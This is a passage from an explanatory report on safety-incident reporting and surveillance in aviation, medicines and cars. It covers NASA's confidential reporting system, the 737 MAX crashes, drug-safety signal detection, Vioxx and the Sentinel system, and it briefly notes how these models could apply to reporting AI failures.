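1. Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
2. If the report describes a hazard that someone should deal with, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible, without any identifying details.
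3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up what happened, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start.
4. NASA returns the strip at the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a time stamp. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts combine reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the people involved and add selected cases to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

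Once NASA returns the strip, it no longer has the pilot's name to reveal, and the pilot can prove that they filed a report if the FAA later opens a case. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

Pilots who file reports have two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against them, except in cases of crimes or accidents. Because the FAA can also learn of violations from other sources, such as radar records showing that a pilot strayed from an assigned altitude, it waives the penalty for many of these violations if the pilot filed a report in time.

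The waiver has become narrower since the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) first set out NASA's role:

| | 1976 terms | 2021 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Within 5 days of the incident | Within 10 days of the violation, or of when the person knew or should have known of it |
| Who is protected | Everyone involved, if anyone reported the incident | The person who reported it |
| Past record | No condition | No violation found by the FAA in the previous 5 years |
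| Effect | No disciplinary action | The FAA may record a violation, but imposes no fine or suspension |
| Limits | No waiver for accidents or crimes; the FAA could punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct using other evidence | No waiver for accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or a lack of competence |

Under the 1976 terms, a careless pilot could escape punishment because someone else had reported the incident. The later terms give each person involved a reason to file, so NASA may get several accounts of the same event. They also stop a pilot from using reports to escape penalties repeatedly. The FAA gives up some punishments in exchange for information about mistakes, most of which it would otherwise never have heard about. This makes sense for honest errors, which punishment does little to prevent, but much less sense for deliberate violations. It is harder to decide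 whether companies that develop AI should get similar immunity, because a company may gain financially from the conduct it reports.

NASA cannot correct a hazard itself, so it relies on the recipients of its alerts to do so. In 2023 it warned Los Angeles airport that pilots could mistake a closed area of pavement for a taxiway. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but agreed to repaint and enlarge the "X" marking it as closed. Another alert led the FAA to correct a navigation chart that differed from the one its controllers were using. Many pilots notice a defective sign or chart, but few would think it worth a formal complaint.

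Alerts are rare compared with reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It publishes lessons from many of the other reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, where pilots can read their colleagues' own accounts of their mistakes. The FAA and other agencies can also request a quick analysis of all the reports on a subject.

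NASA says the reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and activity during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that it is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Britain, Canada and other countries have copied the system, as have American railways and hospitals, and some proposals for reporting AI failures follow the same model.

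### Why more reports may not mean more danger

The number of reports NASA received fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, not because flying had become safer.

By 2023 intake had risen again, to 106,087 reports. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA calls the surge a sign of a healthy safety culture. That may be partly true, but air traffic had also recovered, and the figures alone could not rule out an increase in hazards. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because either a rise or a fall could be interpreted as good news.

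Some reporters also have more reason to file than others. A pilot who has broken a rule gains protection by reporting it, while one who sees a badly lit runway gains nothing. Air traffic controllers filed only 266 of the reports in February 2026, but they have a separate reporting programme, so the count is a poor measure of how often they see problems. Several people may also report the same event.

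Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and analysts choose them partly for what they can teach. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. So if one airport has twice as many database entries per flight as another, it is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) treats fatal accidents per unit of air travel as the most important measure of aviation safety. This rate is reliable because fatal accidents are hard to miss and airlines keep good records of their flights. But a safe airline may go decades without a fatal accident, so it needs a way to measure danger before anyone dies.

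### Learning from flights that land safely

In routine flight data monitoring, airlines copy data from ordinary flights and run it through software that looks for unusual events, such as a steep descent close to the ground or a landing too far along the runway. This is active surveillance, and because the data includes uneventful flights, airlines can calculate how often these events occur.

The flight recorder shows what the aircraft did, but often not why. An airline that sees a steep descent may need to ask the pilots whether a controller kept them too high, they misread the chart, or they were avoiding a storm. Many airlines leave these conversations to a trusted go-between, often a pilot from the union, so that managers see the trends without learning who was flying.

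Pooling the data reveals problems that no airline could identify alone. Suppose an airline's aircraft receive terrain warnings on 5 of 1,000 approaches to one airport. The airline might suspect its own training. If nine other airlines have the same figures, for a total of 50 warnings in 10,000 approaches, the more likely cause is the route they all follow. Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have combined flight data, voluntary reports and radar tracks in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. It removes the airlines' identities so that competitors and regulators cannot use the data against them. Such a programme could have shown in 1974 whether other crews were descending too early towards Dulles.

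Airlines share this information only if they trust the recipients. In Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), the NTSB's chief data officer, Warren Randolph, says that government and industry began working together after a series of crashes in the 1990s, and that companies needed protection from enforcement before they would take part. He credits information sharing with helping to lower the rate of fatal accidents in general aviation, which covers private and business flying, but says that the improvement is levelling off. The protections also prevent outsiders from examining most of the pooled data, so they depend on the FAA and the airlines to notice safety problems in it.

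### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric motor that the software was using and flew on to Jakarta. They did not record this remedy in the maintenance log, or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight. Lion Air flew the aircraft again the next morning. The fault recurred, the new crew did not find the remedy, and all 189 people on board died. As at Dulles in 1974, the crew did not know what an earlier crew had learned from surviving the same fault.

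Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this emergency to their flight manuals. In December its analysts estimated that leaving the software uncorrected would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing.

The estimate of fifteen crashes covered several decades and an eventual fleet of nearly 5,000 aircraft, so the immediate risk was much smaller than the total suggests. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the fleet would accumulate about 150,000 aircraft-years, or 10,000 for each crash. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft at the time, which would accumulate at most about 150 aircraft-years over the next four and a half months. On this rough calculation, the chance of another crash in that period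 was 1 or 2%. A regulator could persuade itself that this risk was tolerable while it waited for new software.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again pushed its nose down, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Two crashes in such a small fleet suggest that the FAA's estimate was much too low, though the FAA may have been very unlucky. The estimate depended on how often the sensor would fail and how well pilots would respond, and the FAA had little experience of either with this software. Even if the estimate had been right, 1 or 2% would have been a high risk to accept for a few months' flying, when the fault could kill everyone on board.

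China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA initially said it saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents, and did not let airlines fly it again until November 2020. Before the second crash, the FAA already knew about the fault, had an estimate of its consequences and had the legal power to ground the fleet.

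### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the disaster partly to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to the landing path for one of the runways. Pilots and controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot looks for the other aircraft and keeps clear of it. This is difficult at night over a brightly lit city.

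Within six weeks of the collision, the NTSB had searched existing records for close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft at the airport. The records covered 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024.

| Distance between the aircraft | Encounters | Per 100,000 take-offs and landings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1,611 |
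| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 9 |

The larger figure includes many encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were in no immediate danger. The 85 closest encounters are more alarming, since they amount to about one every two weeks for more than three years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics notes that voluntary reports of near mid-air collisions may be unrepresentative. These figures avoid most of the problems with such reports because the NTSB defined a close encounter consistently and knew how many flights there had been.

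The FAA could have made the same count before the collision. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the agency's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data, and its failure to act on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision near the airport. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* also lists more immediate factors: the helicopter was above its permitted altitude, its crew missed part of a radio message, and the collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft had limitations. One of these alone would have caused no harm on most days, but the route left very little room for error.

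Aviation had solved the problem that kept United's warning from reaching TWA in 1974. The FAA had the evidence about Washington, but collecting it did not oblige anyone to examine it or move the route. If the FAA had set a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of very close encounters per month, and required a review of the route whenever encounters exceeded it, someone would have had to explain why helicopters were still flying there. Grid operators already follow a rule like this, the N-1 criterion with its 30-minute limit.

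The NTSB's investigation produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The board addressed 33 of the recommendations to the FAA and the rest to the Army and the departments responsible for defence and transport. AVweb reported that in September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 unacceptable.

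One disputed recommendation concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already do this, but many cannot receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB wants the FAA to require receivers that show pilots the surrounding traffic and sound an alert. In its simulations, such equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before the collision. Homendy said the board had been making this recommendation for decades.

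The FAA has issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four other cities and begun reviews in six more. But according to the NTSB, the FAA has not said whether it will require the receivers. The NTSB can keep its recommendation open and continue to criticise the delay, but only the FAA or Congress can make them compulsory.

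## Medicines: from doctors' reports to searching health records

Harm from a medicine is harder to notice than an air crash because it can look like ordinary illness or bad luck. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain in 1958, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, as Vargesson (2015) recounts in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Many had missing or very short arms or legs, and as many as 40% of the worst-affected babies died.

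German doctors reported the first cases in 1959, but thalidomide stayed on sale in Germany until 27 November 1961. One reason was that the drug damages an embryo between about 20 and 36 days after conception, and nobody saw the damage until the birth, months later. The Conversation's *Remind me again what is thalidomide* also attributes the delay to the separation between medical specialties, since the doctors who prescribed sedatives did not examine newborn babies. Brand names hid the connection too. Lenz (1962), in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, listed seven other names for the drug that Germans knew as Contergan.

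Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on* describes two of the plausible arguments made by thalidomide's defenders. Some women had taken the drug while pregnant and had healthy babies, and some mothers of affected babies did not remember taking it. Researchers later found that the mothers of healthy babies could have taken it outside the weeks when it was dangerous. They also found that a flu remedy called Grippex contained thalidomide, so the other mothers could have taken it without knowing.

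In Sydney, nurses noticed that several malformed babies had the same obstetrician, William McBride, according to the American educational website EDSITEment. McBride linked the malformations to thalidomide in June 1961 and persuaded his hospital to stop using it, but his letter to the medical journal *The Lancet* did not appear until 16 December. He wrote that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of all babies had some congenital abnormality. As with United Airlines' warning about Dulles, one organisation had acted on a danger that others had no reliable way to learn about.

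Widukind Lenz, a children's doctor in Hamburg, investigated independently and found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, a result he presented on 18 November 1961, according to Sydney University Press. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns had the new malformations, while other malformations had not become more common. If doctors had merely become better at recording birth defects, the other kinds should have risen too. The location of cases also implicated the drug, since West Germany had thousands and East Germany, where it was not on sale, had none.

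The manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, had rejected suspicions about its product, and the withdrawals began only after newspapers published the findings, according to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, kept asking for more data. She worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and the lack of evidence about pregnancy.

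Better testing might have prevented the disaster. *The History of Thalidomide* finds that nobody had given the drug to pregnant animals before doctors gave it to patients. Governments responded by demanding more tests and setting up systems to catch harms that tests would still miss.

### The Yellow Card

On 4 May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, chair of Britain's new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country, asking them to report promptly "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment". The reply-paid cards were yellow, which gave the scheme its name. TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) describes the rules, most of which were meant to make reporting easy. Doctors did not have to prove that the drug had caused the problem. Health ministers also promised never to use the reports to discipline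 doctors or question the cost of their prescriptions, and American pilots got comparable protection 12 years later.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a damaged liver who started a new drug three weeks earlier. She fills in a card with the drug, the reaction, and the patient's age and initials. Instead of the patient's name, she writes a code that only her practice can match to a person. Staff at the medicines regulator, now the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, add the report to a database. If they need a blood test result or want to know whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug, they write to the doctor and quote the code. They compare the report with others about the same drug and take worrying patterns to an independent committee of experts. The regulator can then add a warning, change the dose, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from the market.

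The review lists 14 major hazards that the scheme helped to identify between 1995 and 2003. Four led to a ban, suspension or withdrawal. For example, the antipsychotic sertindole was withdrawn by its manufacturer in 1998 after reports of sudden cardiac deaths. It returned in 2002 with stronger warnings. For the other ten hazards, the regulator mainly changed the warnings, the dose or the advice on monitoring patients.

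At first only doctors and dentists could report. The 2004 review recommended accepting reports from patients, who may notice things their doctors miss. The James Lind Library gives an example from outside the scheme, in which a young woman developed a rare vaginal tumour and her mother suggested that the cause might be diethylstilboestrol, a drug the mother had taken while pregnant with her two decades earlier. Britain now accepts patients' reports. By 2024 the scheme had received more than a million reports in total, according to AWTTC's *Yellow Card Centre Wales' Medicine Safety Day 2024* (2024).

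A small country may see only one or two cases of a rare reaction to a medicine, too few to distinguish from chance. In 1963 the World Health Assembly called on governments to collect and share information on serious reactions, and in 1968 ten countries began to pool their reports. The programme had 178 members, including associate members, in November 2023, according to St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health's *St Vincent the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance Drug Information Centre background*. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, runs the shared database for the World Health Organization (WHO). The database held more than 40 million reports by February 2025, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database*.

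### How analysts find a signal

No one can read 40 million reports, so analysts use statistics to decide which ones to examine. They start with a two-by-two table for one drug and one reaction. In this invented example, a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them concern the drug.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
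| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

Liver failure makes up 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports, or 2%. It makes up 200 of the 99,000 reports on other drugs, or about 0.2%. The proportional reporting ratio divides the first share by the second:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (200/99,000) = 9.9

Liver failure therefore makes up almost ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. If the shares were the same, this drug would have about two reports of liver failure instead of 20.

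*Risk of drug-induced angioedema* uses common thresholds for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of 2 or more, and a chi-squared value of 4 or more. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 146, so chance is a very poor explanation. According to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, the British regulator uses this ratio, while the Dutch centre uses the reporting odds ratio, (a/b)/(c/d). The odds ratio in this example is 10.1, so the choice of measure matters little here.

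A ratio of 9.9 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the drug causes liver failure. Doctors may prescribe it to people whose livers are already failing. Or a newspaper may have linked the drug to liver failure, leading doctors to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have. If publicity brought in another 20 reports of liver failure, the ratio would rise to 19 even though the drug was no more dangerous than before.

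Publicity about a different drug can have the opposite effect. Suppose it prompts 1,000 extra reports of liver failure among the other drugs, raising c from 200 to 1,200. The ratio for the original drug falls to 1.7, below the usual threshold, so its 20 cases no longer stand out. Analysts can guard against this by repeating the calculation without the publicised drug.

*Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* compares cancer drugs in this way and treats such results as hypotheses, not as measures of absolute risk or cause. To test a hypothesis, investigators read the individual reports and check whether the reaction began after the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether anything else could explain it. They also look for a plausible biological mechanism and compare users with similar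 people who did not take the drug.

### Missing patients and missing reports

The table does not show how many people took the drug, so it cannot give the rate of reports per user. Twenty reports of liver failure would be 1 per 500 users if 10,000 people took the drug and 1 per 500,000 if 10 million did, but the reporting ratio would be 9.9 in both cases.

Sales figures can give a rough estimate of how many people take a drug, but the number of adverse reactions is also uncertain because doctors report so few of them. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions, for example among a hospital's patients, and compared what they found with official reports. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported to the official system. The middle half of the estimates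 ran from 82% to 98%.

If 94% of cases go unreported, the 20 reports of liver failure would represent about 330 cases. At 82% they would represent about 110, and at 98% about 1,000. The unreported share varies so much between drugs and reactions that analysts cannot safely apply the median to a particular drug.

Some of this under-reporting does little harm. The Yellow Card scheme asks doctors to report every suspected reaction to new drugs but only serious ones to established drugs, so they don't need to report minor reactions to established drugs, such as an upset stomach. But doctors also failed to report most serious reactions. In the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%.

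García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that an earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge of reporting and attitudes towards it. Doctors who believe that only proven reactions are worth reporting will wait for proof that may never come. TSO's review rejected a legal duty to report because such duties had not raised reporting rates in other countries. Convenience seems to help more. British reports rose in 1986 after the authorities put Yellow Cards in doctors' prescription pads. They also rose in 2000, when a mass vaccination campaign against meningitis C gave many more children than usual a new vaccine.

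Gailmard and colleagues use health care's reporting systems as a model for collecting reports of AI failures. A reporting system for AI built on that model would also have a problem with underreporting, and chatbot users have no professional duty to report failures.

### Vioxx and the limits of suspicion

Thalidomide caused an injury that doctors almost never saw otherwise, so a few cases were enough to make them suspicious. The painkiller rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, and a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack rarely suspects a painkiller. Even if doctors had reported every suspicion, the Yellow Card scheme or its American equivalent could easily have missed the problem.

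The evidence linking Vioxx to heart attacks came from clinical trials. Merck had developed Vioxx to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers and tested it against one of them, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results, published in November 2000, confirmed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. But 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

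Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. But naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, a much bigger effect than aspirin has. In 2005 the journal that published the trial revealed that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and said that at least two of the article's authors had known about them in time to include them. The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date set for the analysis.

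The FDA considered the trial at a public meeting in February 2001, but the heart attack results did not appear on the drug's label until April 2002. The agency could not simply order Merck to change the wording, so it had to negotiate. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about the drug's risks, while the agency's drug-safety staff could only advise. A similar conflict of interest had led Congress to separate crash investigators from aviation regulators.

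A second trial settled the question, this time by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Merck ran it in about 2,600 people to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Those taking Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. That is about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

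Researchers disagreed about how early Merck and the FDA could have known about the increased risk of heart attack. Peter Jüni and colleagues in Switzerland combined the trials in the order they were completed, and concluded in *The Lancet* in 2004 that the increased risk was already clear by the end of 2000. Merck disputed their choice of trials. The disagreement would have mattered less if someone had been responsible for updating such an analysis whenever a new trial finished.

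### Counting the heart attacks

In 2005, David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues published an estimate of the harm Vioxx had done in *The Lancet*. They first studied the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California, who had taken painkillers. They matched each patient who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with about four similar patients who had not, and compared the painkillers the two groups were taking. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with Vioxx than with celecoxib, a similar drug.

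To estimate the national toll, they used a simple formula:

excess cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

To estimate the harm from Vioxx, researchers took a relative risk of 2 for standard doses and 5 for high doses from Merck's trials. Earlier studies of similar patients gave background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. At the lower rate, 1,000 people taking a standard dose for a year would have 7.9 extra heart attacks, and 1,000 taking a high dose would have about 32. American pharmacies had dispensed roughly 107 million Vioxx prescriptions, and the researchers estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

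That range understates the uncertainty because it mostly reflects the two background rates. In the second Merck trial, the relative risk of clotting events was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. If the relative risk were 1.19, standard doses would have caused only about a fifth as many cases as Graham assumed, and if it were 3.11, about twice as many. Even at the low end, many thousands of people would have been harmed, and health insurers already held records of most of their prescriptions and hospital stays.

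### Sending the question to the data

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The law let the FDA require a company to study a drug after approval and order it to change the drug's label. It also required the agency to build a system for actively searching health records that would cover 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The FDA tested a pilot version from 2009 and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016.

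Sentinel leaves medical records with the insurers and health organisations that already hold them. A single government database of everyone's records would have been an obvious target for hackers and caused a political fight about privacy. Each organisation copies its data into a common format, so a heart attack or a 30-day prescription is recorded the same way everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to the organisations, which run it on their own computers, check the output and return mostly totals. Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new painkiller causes more heart attacks than an old one, and two insurers return these hypothetical results.

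| | New drug: patient-years | New drug: heart attacks | Old drug: patient-years | Old drug: heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 10,000 | 90 | 20,000 | 120 |
| Insurer B | 5,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 60 |
| Total | 15,000 | 140 | 30,000 | 180 |

The rates are 9.3 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years for the new drug and 6.0 for the old one. The FDA can calculate these rates without seeing any patient's file, and AI developers could in principle answer regulators' questions about usage data in the same way. The calculation also has the denominator that the Yellow Card lacks, and it includes heart attacks that no doctor attributed to the drug.

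The comparison is fair only if the two groups of patients are alike. Doctors might give the new drug to sicker patients, so the program usually matches or weights patients by age, illnesses and other medicines before comparing the groups. It can adjust only for what the records contain. Insurance claims seldom show whether someone smokes, and they miss drugs bought without a prescription. Claims also take months to settle, so the newest data are incomplete.

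The blood thinner dabigatran shows both the value of these searches and their limits. After dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The drug might have been more dangerous than warfarin, the older alternative, or doctors might have been more likely to report bleeding from a new drug than from a familiar one. In 2012 the FDA searched the records in the Sentinel pilot and found more bleeding in the brain and gut among new users of warfarin, which suggested that the reports had exaggerated dabigatran's danger. But this analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. A larger study of Medicare patients, which the FDA published in 2014, found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the gut, a risk the first search had missed.

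Searching health records for a particular harm also requires someone to suspect it first, so the FDA has added methods that scan thousands of diagnoses at once for any that occur unexpectedly often after people start a drug. These scans can find harms nobody suspected, but they produce more false leads than a search for one suspected harm.

### Looking repeatedly without too many false alarms

A regulator would like to check a new drug every week instead of waiting years for a final analysis, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for harm. Suppose a drug is harmless and an analyst tests it once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she tests the accumulating data five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%, and with enough tests a false alarm becomes almost certain. Twenty separate experiments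 would give a 64% chance; the chance is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data.

Sequential testing solves this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. One method, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for monitoring vaccines, compares the number of cases observed so far, c, with the number expected if the product is harmless, μ. Whenever c is larger than μ, it calculates

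score = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

The score measures how much better the data fit an increased risk than no increase. Before monitoring begins, the analysts decide when it will end and use that end point to calculate a threshold. If they plan to stop when 20 cases would be expected without any increase in risk, the threshold is about 3.6.

Suppose the analysts have expected 4 cases so far. If they were testing only once, they would call 9 cases significant, since chance would produce at least that many only about 2% of the time. In the sequential test, 9 cases give a score of 2.3 and 10 give 3.2, both too low to raise an alarm. The test raises an alarm at 11 cases, when the score reaches 4.1. The analysts can check every day, but they must wait for two more cases than a single test would need.

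If a drug doubles the risk, the score typically reaches the threshold once about 19 cases have occurred where about 9 were expected. At the lower of Graham's background rates, that takes around 1,200 patient-years of use. Americans took Vioxx for millions of patient-years, so a large network could have collected enough cases soon after the launch, even allowing for slow insurance claims.

The main difficulty would have been estimating how many heart attacks to expect. If the analysts had assumed 7.9 per 1,000 patient-years when the true background rate was 12.4, the observed number would have been 57% higher than expected even if Vioxx had been harmless. The sequential test would eventually have raised a false alarm, because it accounts only for chance variation and assumes the baseline is correct. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing the drug with a similar one over the same period,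 as Graham did with celecoxib.

### The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

In 2021 American regulators had to act within days on a handful of cases. On 27 February the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine against COVID-19. In March, European doctors reported an unusual disorder in patients who had received a similar vaccine from AstraZeneca. The patients had blood clots, often in the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. American officials therefore knew what to look for when similar reports reached their own passive reporting system for vaccines.

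| Date | Day after authorisation | Known American cases | Doses given | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 45 | 6 | about 6.8 million | Recommended a pause |
| 23 April 2021 | 55 | 15 | about 8 million | Lifted the pause and added a warning |
| 5 May 2022 | 432 | 60 | about 18.6 million | Restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another |

The first six patients were all women between 18 and 48, and one had died. This was fewer than one case per million doses, but a clot in the brain with a low platelet count is so rare that six cases within two weeks of vaccination were hard to explain by chance. The pause was also meant to alert doctors quickly, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this disorder worse.

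During the ten-day pause, the number of known cases more than doubled, although the number of doses rose by less than a fifth. Some patients had fallen ill since the first count, and doctors now recognised and reported cases they might have missed before. For women aged 18 to 49, the rate was about 7 per million doses.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, compared this risk with the vaccine's benefits. Its advisers saw estimates that using the vaccine for all adults again would prevent roughly 600 to 1,400 deaths from COVID-19 over six months and cause about 26 cases of the clotting disorder. They voted 10 to 4 to resume its use, with one abstention. Some who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

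Doctors' reports worked better here than a search of records would have. If the true rate was 2 per million doses, records of 200,000 vaccinated people would have contained 0.4 cases on average, and most likely none. Vioxx, by contrast, caused a small increase in a common illness across millions of people. Health records could have revealed that increase, but individual doctors could hardly have noticed it.

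Critics argued that the pause frightened people away from vaccination and that a warning would have been enough. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines in the European Union, issued a warning on 20 April, though the company had already delayed its European deliveries. The agency added the disorder to the vaccine's list of side effects and said the benefits still outweighed the risks. Defenders of the pause said people would trust the other vaccines more if they saw the authorities react openly to a rare danger.

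The vaccine's reputation clearly suffered. In a poll later that month by KFF, an American health research organisation, 46% of adults were confident that it was safe, compared with 69% for each of the two other vaccines in use. It is much less clear that the pause damaged confidence in all the vaccines or reduced vaccination overall. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at about the time the pause began and then fell, but by then most people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had also made up less than 5% of the doses given until then.

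### American and European practice in 2026

American and European regulators now use both reports and record searches. In the European Union, companies and national authorities send reports of suspected reactions to a shared database, EudraVigilance. Since 2012 the EMA has had a separate safety committee, which assesses signals at its monthly meetings. Safety specialists therefore have a more formal role at the EMA than they had at the FDA during the Vioxx affair, although for many medicines the committee that recommends approvals still adopts the final opinion. Revised EU rules on how companies monitor the database and pass on signals took effect in February 2026.

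In 2022 the EMA also began building its own version of Sentinel, called DARWIN EU. Hospitals, registries and other organisations keep their patients' records, convert them to a common format and run the EMA's queries. By early 2025 the network covered about 180 million patients. Many European records come from family doctors and hospitals instead of insurers, so they can include test results and diagnoses that American claims lack. However, they differ more from one country to the next.

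In August 2025 the FDA began publishing its reports of suspected reactions to medicines every day instead of every three months, so outside researchers can now spot patterns sooner. The British review of 2004 had advised against giving outsiders real-time access, because the regulator needed time to act on a hazard and to remove personal details that people had included in their reports by mistake. Daily publication also makes it easier to present a count of unverified reports as a count of injuries, as people often did with the COVID-19 vaccines.

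Many poorer countries still collect few reports and have no linked health records to search. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution to strengthen the monitoring of medicines. According to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, the resolution stresses detecting signals in time, communicating risks well and countering misinformation.

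## Cars: crash data, recalls and the first reporting rules for automated driving

A car crash is much easier to notice than a drug's side effect, but Americans did not look seriously for causes other than the driver until the 1960s. Police officers at the scene had to decide who had broken the law, so their reports recorded speeding and drunkenness and seldom mentioned the object that had killed the victim. The officers could usually find a driver's mistake, because most drivers make some. Carmakers preferred campaigns for better driving to rules about how they built cars.

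A few doctors and engineers asked why one person died in a crash that another survived. When a car hits a wall, the people inside keep moving until they hit something, which in 1950s cars was often a rigid steering column or a metal dashboard. A column that collapsed on impact could save a driver's life even if his own mistake had caused the crash.

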